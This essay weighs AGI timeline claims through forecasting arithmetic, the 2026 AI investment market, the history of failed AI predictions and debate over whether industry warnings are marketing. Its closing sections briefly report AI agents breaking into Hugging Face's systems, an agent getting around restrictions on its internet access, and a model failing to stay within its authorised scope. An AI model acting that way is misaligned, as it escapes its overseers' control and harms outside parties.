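If a forecaster gave AGI by the end of 2029 a 30% chance in 2024, the squares of her later changes should add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average by the time the outcome is known. Suppose she went up to 60% in early 2025, back to 30% that autumn and up to 60% again in 2026. The squares of those three changes of 0.3 add up to 0.27, which is already more than the expected total, with three years left. One person could exceed it through bad luck, but if most forecasters did, they would be overreacting to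 news. The test requires each forecaster's probability for one fixed event over several years, which company leaders do not provide.

On the available evidence, the swings in optimism about AGI look like people updating on real news, with some exaggeration in each direction. A single Gartner cycle has one peak, but optimism rose, fell and rose again within about fifteen months. Counting this as two or three cycles would leave the model predicting only that moods change, because a cycle could then last any length of time and restart at any point.

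### How investors can lose while a technology spreads

Hype consists of exaggerated claims about a technology. In a bubble, the prices of shares or other assets rise far above what future profits could justify. The two often occur together, but investors can overpay even when the claims are modest, and they can lose money on a technology that does everything its promoters promised.

British railways in the 1840s are the standard example. Investors rushed into railway companies, and Parliament authorised thousands of miles of new line. Share prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen by about two-thirds by 1850, as construction costs rose and rival lines competed for the same passengers. The network more than doubled in length over those five years, so the promoters were right that railways would grow, but they had overestimated the dividends.

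The dot-com crash followed a similar course. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Internet use kept growing during the crash. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, but the company survived and became one of the largest in the world. Several telecommunications firms went bankrupt after laying far more fibre-optic cable than anyone then needed, and later internet companies used the capacity cheaply.

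Stringham compares the AI boom with the internet in 1996, when some parts were wildly overvalued and others undervalued. Someone who recognises a bubble can still be years early. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in the markets, but the Nasdaq did not crash for more than three years, and it almost quadrupled in that time.

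The railways and the internet are also biased examples, because people remember them for having succeeded. The Economist estimates that six in ten technologies never leave the trough. The two examples show that a technology can succeed after a crash, which is a much weaker claim than that it will.

### The market at the end of 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their planned spending for the whole year rose sharply between January and July, then levelled off.

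| Planned capital spending in 2026, in billions of dollars | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | Over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The total is about three times what the four companies spent in 2024, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Microsoft's small cut doesn't indicate lost confidence, because it happened when other companies delivered capacity late. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. Spending that much would exceed the cash their businesses bring in by about $163 billion.

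Until recently these companies could pay for the build-out from their own profits. In the third quarter only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares. Outside investors' opinion therefore matters more than it did a year ago, and it has worsened. The four companies lost $900 billion in market value on the Thursday after their results.

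Alphabet accounted for more than half of that loss. Its shares fell 13% in a day, partly because growth in search revenue slowed as users read summaries written by its Gemini model instead of clicking on links. Meanwhile, revenue at its cloud business, which rents out computing power, had more than doubled.

Fund managers became more wary of technology shares and AI spending between October and November, according to Bank of America's monthly survey. Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* reports that 193 managers took part between 6 and 12 November, and that 169 of them, managing $461 billion, answered the global questions. In October, managers who held more technology shares than their benchmark index outnumbered those who held less by 37 percentage points. That gap narrowed to 12 points in November, the steepest monthly fall since June 2006. A record net 38% thought companies were investing too much.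 About 52% expected at least one of the giant data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months, up from 30% in October. An AI bubble was the most feared risk, named by 34%, up from 23% in October, as Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) also reports.

Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* quotes the bank's strategist, Michael Hartnett, as writing "Euphoria on boom & AI over," but his figures show that some optimism remained. The managers still held more technology than their benchmarks, only 3% expected a recession, and they had cut their cash to 3.6% of assets, which by the bank's rule is a sign of too much optimism. They seem to have become doubtful about the price of AI shares and the scale of the spending, though the survey had no question about when AGI would arrive.

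An index of chip companies fell 27% between early October and mid-November. On 4 December Nvidia fell 7.8% and another chip index 6.4%, though that index was still 32% higher than at the start of the year, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). One cause of that day's fall was related to AI, a report that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets. But Nvidia was also delaying a quarterly filing after a scandal involving its chief executive, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the consulting firm RSM US, said in NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data* that the AI bubble was "deflating" rather than bursting.

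In the middle of this, on 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the previous record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

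This was a success by ordinary measures, but investors had hoped for more. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. After the market fell on 5 November, they were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. At the first day's close, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.8 trillion including those promised to employees and others. Some of the demand was also automatic. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) includes an estimate that funds that copy a stock index may have to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, whatever their managers think of AI.

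Investors with many different beliefs could pay such a price, so it isn't necessarily the market's forecast of AGI. An investor would pay about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic if she gave AGI a 10% chance, thought the company would then be worth $10 trillion in today's money, and otherwise valued it at $0.55 trillion. So would an investor who thinks AGI is nonsense but expects Claude to become as common in offices as the spreadsheet. Investors also have little reason to price in the disasters that Anthropic warns of because, as The Business Times' opinion piece on the listing observes, nothing will matter to them if those happen.

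### What a crash would show

If AI shares collapsed in 2027, the most likely explanation would be that profits were arriving later than investors had assumed, or going to someone else. Competition between laboratories could lower prices and give customers most of the benefit. The companies that build data centres could fail as the fibre-optic firms did, leaving others to use their buildings cheaply. More expensive borrowing could also lower share prices without any news about AI. None of these would show that the models had stopped improving, or that Hassabis was wrong about 2029.

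A crash would still be some evidence that AGI is far off, because disappointing models are one possible cause. It could also delay AGI directly. 80,000 Hours expects 2028 to 2032 to be decisive, because until then the industry can grow by drawing chips, electricity and skilled staff away from other uses. After that, little will be left to divert, and the next step might be a single model that costs $1 trillion to train. Investors who had just lost heavily would be slow to fund it.

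Suppose, for illustration, that a crash before 2029 has a 45% chance if AGI does not arrive by the end of 2031 and a 30% chance if it does. A crash would then be evidence against AGI by that date, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Someone who had given AGI by then a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) should lower her estimate to about 18% (odds of 1 to 4.5) after a crash. That is a drop of seven percentage points, though critics would probably treat such a crash as settling the argument.

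## Earlier predictions of human-level AI and why they failed

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and no machine matched people across most cognitive tasks by any of the predicted dates that have passed. Critics cite this record to argue that AGI is hype. The people who made these predictions were mostly knowledgeable and sincere. They ran the leading laboratories and had written the field's most impressive programs, yet some were wrong by decades. Critics ask why Hassabis's or Amodei's expertise should protect them from the same error.

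*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that by 2018 the research project AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions varied widely in quality, and a few of the best known show how well-informed people went wrong.

### Chess and the first boom

On 14 November 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. He added, without giving a date, that in "a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Simon had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, another AI pioneer, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

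Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's evidence at length. He cited a handful of programs. One proved theorems, one distinguished the letter O from the letter A, and one designed small electric motors. Another played draughts fairly well, and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

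IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than predicted. Many researchers of Simon's generation had believed that a program that mastered chess would capture the core of human thinking, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

Simon mistook progress on narrow tasks for general progress. In the same talk, he distinguished problems with clear rules and goals from problems without them, such as drafting a policy on sick leave. He said most of an executive's important decisions were closer to the second kind, and he thought the new programs had begun to solve problems of that kind too. But most of his examples, including theorem-proving and chess, had exact rules and a clear test of success.

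In 1960 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". (People often cite this from his 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation*.) Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early predictions for Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and in face-to-face services. That context softens his forecast about jobs more than his forecast about machines, since a person can keep a job that a machine is able to do if the machine is worth more elsewhere. His claim about what machines would be able to do was clear enough, and it had not come true by 1980.

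The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly changed his predicted date, much as Hassabis has. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for a machine that would set off an explosion of scientific progress. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so his estimate of the wait had grown from 20 years to 24.

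### The remark that Minsky denied

The most famous prediction of the period, which Marvin Minsky may never have made, appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. An article by Brad Darrach quoted Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself.

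Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a rebuttal. He would have wanted to disown such a quotation even if it were accurate, but Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article. Bertram Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the moon alone for months.

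Critics would lose little by dropping the quotation, because Minsky published a similar prediction in 1967. He wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997.

Minsky underestimated how much remained to be done. In a 1961 discussion, he said that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than that computer. Since he took the possibility seriously, he evidently thought that the main thing missing was the right program.

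### The Lighthill report and the first AI winter

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a distinguished expert on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, to advise it on which AI projects to fund. In *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) found that most researchers admitted to disappointment with the previous twenty-five years. Programs worked well only when programmers had built in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one kind of problem. The general methods researchers had hoped for kept failing.

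He blamed what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that has 30 options at each step and looks ten steps ahead must consider 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 590 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two steps further, because each extra step multiplies the work by 30. Methods that did well on toy problems therefore failed on larger ones.

While Lighthill was writing in 1972, "able and respected scientists" wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He suggested comparing such claims with how earlier ones had turned out, and critics make the same argument now. He was right about those predictions but too pessimistic about machine recognition of handwriting, which he thought was "completely out of reach". Banks and post offices were using it by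 the 1990s.

The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, and the American defence research agency DARPA also cut its funding. Historians often call this the first AI winter, a period when money and interest fall sharply after a boom. They disagree about how severe it was, and Nils Nilsson, one of the field's own historians, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

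John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, attacked the report but conceded part of its case. He wrote in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that every now and then somebody invents a general scheme for intelligent behaviour, believes any problem will fit into it, and publishes predictions on that basis. The predictions would have been reasonable if the schemes had worked. He asked inventors to express their hopes more cautiously, though he thought one such scheme would most likely prove adequate eventually.

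Most researchers were more cautious than the people critics quote. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992 and, on most definitions, the second by 2022, so the largest group was right.

### Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation

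AI became a business in the early 1980s. Expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists, did useful work on narrow problems. One called R1 helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

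In 1981, Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The planners wanted machines that could converse, translate and reason, using new hardware that ran many steps of logical inference at once. American and British governments and companies saw this as a threat and put money into AI again. By the time the project ended in 1992, its engineers had built experimental computers that did logical inference very fast, but people could not hold a conversation with them. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become so cheap and fast that specialized ones were hard to sell.

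The planners overlooked a hard step here too. Fast inference is useful only after someone has written down the relevant knowledge as rules, and nobody knew how to do that for the everyday knowledge behind a conversation. The expert systems had the same weakness. They were expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases their rules did not cover. The market for them shrank sharply at the end of the decade, in the second AI winter.

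The AI boom of the 1980s is weaker evidence against AGI than critics often assume. Muehlhauser concludes that it was mainly about selling narrow programs, and that AI researchers were among those trying to restrain it. They introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where senior scientists warned that expectations were too high. A search for published predictions of human-level AI found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992.

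### Driverless cars

In his review of Lighthill, McCarthy correctly predicted that driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would be harder for AI than landing an aircraft, and said that AI was "not nearly ready" for it. Forty years later, many people thought AI was ready to drive. In December 2015 Elon Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in September 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years.

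Neither happened on time, and driverless service has reached fewer places than the public had been told to expect. In 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, but only within defined areas. Staff can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. Human drivers still provide the great majority of rides in the country.

People had assumed that self-driving cars were ready for use because they performed well in demonstrations. A car that needs human help once every thousand miles will complete a 20-mile demonstration without it about 98% of the time, but over a year of driving 10,000 miles it will need help about ten times. American drivers cover about 80 million miles for each road death, so a few hundred miles without a problem are almost no evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. Most of the work was in handling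 rare situations that a demonstration was unlikely to include.

### What a database of predictions showed

Selected examples can support almost any view, so researchers have also counted predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a time for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually the midpoint if the speaker gave a range.

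Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. A date in that range is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant for anyone to check soon. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, and AI forecasters may wait decades for any. They rejected another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's own expected death.

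Journalists repeated a finding, based on a spreadsheet error, that experts were no better than amateurs at predicting human-level AI. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was justified. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Both researchers agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by the speaker's field.

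| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI were far more optimistic than other AI researchers. They may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimists, so the difference doesn't show which group is right.

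The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed, because failed predictions should have shorter timelines than the rest even if people never change how they forecast. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains this with an invented case. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three sets of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two sets of twenty-year predictions and one of thirty-year predictions. Ten-year predictions then make up half of the known failures but only a third of all the predictions. A close match between failed and recent predictions therefore can't show that recent forecasters are repeating old errors.

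AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* kept 65 predictions after removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries. Forecasters still favoured dates a couple of decades away, though less strongly than in the full set, and predictions from before and after 2000 still looked much alike. The forecasters may have
 taken the evidence into account and still reached similar estimates. Someone who always gives human-level AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in the next year will always say, without contradicting herself, that it is as likely as not to arrive within twenty years.

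People who volunteer a prediction also tend to name dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the resulting error at less than ten years. Correcting for that error is useful for a forecast of 2050, but the error could be longer than the entire period covered by a forecast for 2029.

### Turning the record into a probability

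Laplace's rule of succession converts a record of successes and failures into a probability for the next attempt. It assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before the first attempt every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally plausible. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging *p* over all its possible values, with each value weighted by how well it explains those failures, gives

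∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If the record includes *s* successes, the answer is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), with *n* now counting all attempts.

Under Laplace's rule of succession, a critic who counts 20 failed predictions gives the next one a 1/22 chance of success, or about 5%. If she instead counts the three booms (the one that began in the 1950s, expert systems, and driverless cars), the chance is 1/5, even though the history is the same. If she then accepts that only the first boom was about human-level AI, the chance rises to 1/3. Most of that figure comes from the rule's starting assumption that the very first attempt had a 1/2 chance.

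Counting years makes more sense, because the question is whether AGI will exist by a given date. The field got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, seventy years ago. After 70 failures, the chance of failure in the next year is 71/72, then 72/73 in the year after, and so on. Multiplying five of these gives 71/76, which leaves 5/76, or about 7%, for success within five years. Counting in months barely changes the result.

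| What is counted | Failures | Probability | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 20 | 1/22, about 5% | The next prediction comes true |
| Booms | 3 | 1/5, or 20% | The present boom produces human-level AI |
| Booms about human-level AI | 1 | 1/3, about 33% | The same |
| Years since 1956 | 70 | 5/76, about 7% | Human-level AI within five years |
| Years since 2012 | 14 | 5/20, or 25% | The same |

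The last row starts in 2012, about when neural networks trained on large amounts of data began to displace older methods. Anyone who considers the earlier research a different field will prefer that row, which gives nearly four times the probability under the same rule.

Any new case belongs to many sets of past cases, and each set gives a different probability, which is known as the reference-class problem. An optimist could ignore past predictions and count the famous games that researchers set out to win. Computers have beaten the best players at draughts, chess, Go and poker, four successes in four attempts, so Laplace's rule gives the next such project a 5/6 chance of success. AGI is not a game, but it is not much like the General Problem Solver of 1957 either. The record of futurists in general does not help much. Holden Karnofsky searched widely for evidence of their accuracy and reported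 on his blog Cold Takes mainly that it is hard to judge.

### Whether this time is different

Counting each prediction separately overstates the evidence, because many of the predictions were not independent. Simon, Newell and Minsky knew each other and drew on the same few programs, so their errors are closer to one failure than to three. Of the 65 predictions in the cleaned database, 46 come from three sources, which Muehlhauser identifies as the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

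The failed predictions also had longer deadlines than today's claims, with most early optimists speaking of ten years, twenty years or a generation. Among the cases above, the only promise of human-level AI within about five years is the one Minsky denied making. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years therefore has almost no direct precedent. A critic may find that more alarming than reassuring, since a shorter deadline needs stronger evidence.

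Experts have also underestimated progress. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and in 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that machines needed about ten more years to beat top players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Specialists can miss an imminent breakthrough, though Go is a narrow task with exact rules, the kind that misled Simon.

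The most serious objection is that the technology has changed. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report for RAND arguing that the methods of the time could not produce general intelligence, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely right and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus was criticizing programs that followed rules their programmers had written. Current models learn from data, and a single model can write code, translate and discuss a contract, whereas each of Simon's examples did one thing.

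Critics reply that people in every boom had a reason to think theirs was different. Simon had programs that searched by rules of thumb instead of calculating every possibility. Expert systems used specialists' knowledge, which earlier programs had lacked, and the driverless car companies had neural networks that learned to recognize objects. These were real advances, but each lacked something that people noticed only afterwards. If the same is true now, researchers may not yet have identified what is missing.

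That reply is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't settle the question, because people could give it just as easily in the last year before a success. McCarthy's remark about general schemes applies here. Most of them fail, and if one eventually works, its inventors will sound much like those whose schemes failed.

History is best used as a starting point, to be revised in light of what current systems can do. The 7% from counting years is a reasonable starting point because it concerns the right event and time window and doesn't depend on how many people made predictions. Someone who starts there, at odds of 5 to 71, needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 14 to justify thinking AGI by the end of 2031 is as likely as not. If she starts from the 25% from counting since 2012, a ratio of 3 is enough.

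## Whether the speakers' interests explain what they say

Someone who starts from a 7% or 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2031 might raise it after hearing Hassabis and Amodei, who have seen models that outsiders have not, say that AGI is close. Critics think she should leave it where it is. They argue from two premises to a conclusion:

1. AI companies gain when other people believe that AGI is near.
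2. People tend to say what profits them, whether or not they believe it.
3. The leaders' statements are therefore weak evidence that AGI is near.

The companies clearly benefit from claims that AGI is near. Investors who expect AGI will pay for data centres that a maker of office software could not justify, and talented engineers will turn down other jobs to work on it. Governments offer help, and journalists treat each new model as a step towards AGI.

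Hanna and Bender are most concerned about public money and the law. In January 2025 President Trump held a press conference to announce Stargate, a huge data-centre project. Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment company SoftBank, said there that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Hanna and Bender argue that such promises help motivate both projects like Stargate and limits on regulation, such as the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed that year and the Senate later removed. They also think the vagueness of the term "AGI" helps companies avoid accountability.

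The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, focuses more on how AGI displaces other considerations. Its paper *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, dismissed the climate impact of data centres by arguing that people are badly organised to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. Such reasoning can justify almost any expense. If AGI would be worth $1,000 trillion, even a 1% chance of it is worth $10 trillion, far more than anyone is spending on data centres. The institute adds that a goal that always seems close but is never reached keeps money flowing into ever larger models, which only a handful of companies can afford to build.

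### Warnings as advertising

Companies can also profit from fear. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour quotes this definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and applies it to warnings of human extinction. Anyone who warns that AI could kill everybody assumes that AI will become extraordinarily powerful, and a listener who argues about the danger may accept that assumption without noticing.

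*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists other ways such warnings help companies: they let executives dominate the discussion of regulation, draw attention away from present disputes over copyright and surveillance, and allow a company to call for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the products it sells now. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) argues that criti-hype leads to bad regulation because it treats AI as almost omnipotent when many products do not work as advertised.

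Calling a warning criti-hype is a claim about its effect, and it leaves open whether the speaker is sincere and whether the danger is real. Seymour doesn't doubt that the people giving these warnings mean them. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, claims that people who wanted to slow AI down sped it up by insisting that AGI was imminent. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), critics have mostly made their case against existential-risk talk in the media, and hardly any scholars have developed it systematically.

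In 2026 the charge became more specific because the warnings came just before share sales. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already confidentially filed a draft of its listing documents. The company sold its shares about ten weeks after the essay.

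Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, argues in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026) that the industry deliberately talked about existential risk so that AI would seem inevitable and nobody would hold its makers responsible for the harm it causes. He considers the break-ins at least negligent and possibly criminal, and sees the Anthropic listing as a chance for existing investors to cash out. He still thinks AI may one day be transformative, though perhaps not through language models. He makes a reasonable case that the companies have done harm, but that does little to explain why Amodei issued his warnings.

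The investor Michael Burry called the proposed slowdown "self-serving". According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S. on the AI apocalypse*, he thinks it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from Chinese and open-source developers, who are catching up. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

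On the Monday morning after the call to slow down, shares in the chip makers Micron and AMD and the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Nebius each fell by more than 6%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Roger Altman Says AI Is ‘The Greatest Threat Facing The World’*. This is weak evidence against the idea that the call was meant to raise share prices, since investors were also waiting for a meeting of the Federal Reserve. A slowdown could also hurt companies that sell chips while helping a laboratory that is already ahead. But critics who say that fear sells still have to show that it raises share prices.

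### What a statement can show

A likelihood ratio makes the critics' second premise more exact. It compares how likely a leader is to say in public that AGI is near if he believes it with how likely he is to say so if he doesn't. Suppose a believer would say so 90% of the time. If a doubter would also say so 90% of the time, because his investors expect it, the ratio is 1 and the statement is no evidence of what he believes. If a doubter would say so only 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and the statement is some evidence that he believes it. To dismiss the statements completely, a critic has to assume that doubters would say AGI is near as often as believers do.

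The assumption that commercial interests explain what AI leaders say is hard to test because critics find a commercial motive for such different statements. Hanna and Bender connect promises of AGI with lighter regulation, while Burry connects warnings about it with restrictions that would keep rivals out. A company could want both at different times. But if promises, warnings, and calls for fewer or more rules all count as marketing, nothing a leader says could count as evidence against the assumption.

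Speakers' interests are some guide to who would support a slowdown. As expected, Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, opposed it. So did Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Altman and Hassabis supported it, as did Elon Musk, though his company xAI was behind OpenAI and Anthropic and had less of a lead to protect.

Better evidence comes from costly signals, which are actions that would be expensive for someone who did not believe the claim. These can be informative even if few believers take them. Suppose 2% of the employees who think their company is endangering humanity would risk $2 million to say so, and 0.1% of the others would. Believers would then be 20 times as likely as non-believers to take the risk, so taking it would be evidence of sincerity.

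Most of the available evidence concerns danger and has little bearing on dates. A person may sincerely fear that AI will destroy humanity but not expect it to be capable of that until 2060.

### What the speakers said before they had a product

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the marketing theories "clearly false". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he points out that Amodei took part in a long discussion of the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told an interviewer that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety instead of racing. Amodei's 2026 proposal expands on the same idea. This evidence makes it very unlikely that he invented his worries for the 2026 listing, but it includes no forecast of AGI by 2027.

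Shane Legg's 2011 forecast does have a date. When he made it, DeepMind was a year old and had nothing to sell, but it needed investors. Fear of AI was similarly useful to OpenAI. Seymour notes that its founders partly justified creating it in 2015 as a safer competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. So even these early statements could help their speakers raise money.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) offers a similar defence of Musk, noting that he donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics first accused him of raising the alarm for commercial reasons. The donation is some evidence that he was sincere, but it was very small relative to his wealth, and it can't show whether he has been sincere since founding his own AI company.

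Private documents should be more revealing, since they were not written for the public. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email that Altman sent him in May 2015, before they founded the organisation. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He evidently talked about powerful AI in private much as he did in public. But Musk was rich and known to fear AI, and Altman wanted his support, so the email may also have been a sales pitch.

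Another private episode supports the critics. In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, presented executives with a plan to avoid a dangerous arms race between laboratories. Hedley told the *New Yorker*, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. Alexander tells the story to show that Amodei, who had hired Hedley, was sincere. It also shows that some people around Amodei did not share his priorities, which is a reason to judge each speaker separately.

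### Money, resignations and pauses

Some employees have risked a great deal. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though he thought this could cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but he could not have known that. Coxon probably gave up millions, according to Alexander. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* reports that Coxon denied such warnings were a "marketing stunt".

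These resignations are probably the strongest evidence of sincerity, though mostly the sincerity of the people who left. Both men gained attention and influence, so their decisions could be read as self-serving. Kokotajlo now runs a forecasting group whose reputation depends on AGI arriving soon, but he could hardly have counted on that when he resigned. Giving up so much money for a chance of fame would have been a strange gamble for someone who thought AGI was decades away.

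The July 2026 employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* came two months before Amodei's essay, so management did not simply invent pacing as a slogan for the listing. But the letter is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation, because signing requires far less sacrifice and an employee who owns shares in a leading laboratory might also profit from a slowdown that preserved its lead.

The companies have also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. In late September it announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, which the Press Trust of India linked to an agent that had got around restrictions on its internet access. Days later Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release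 of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

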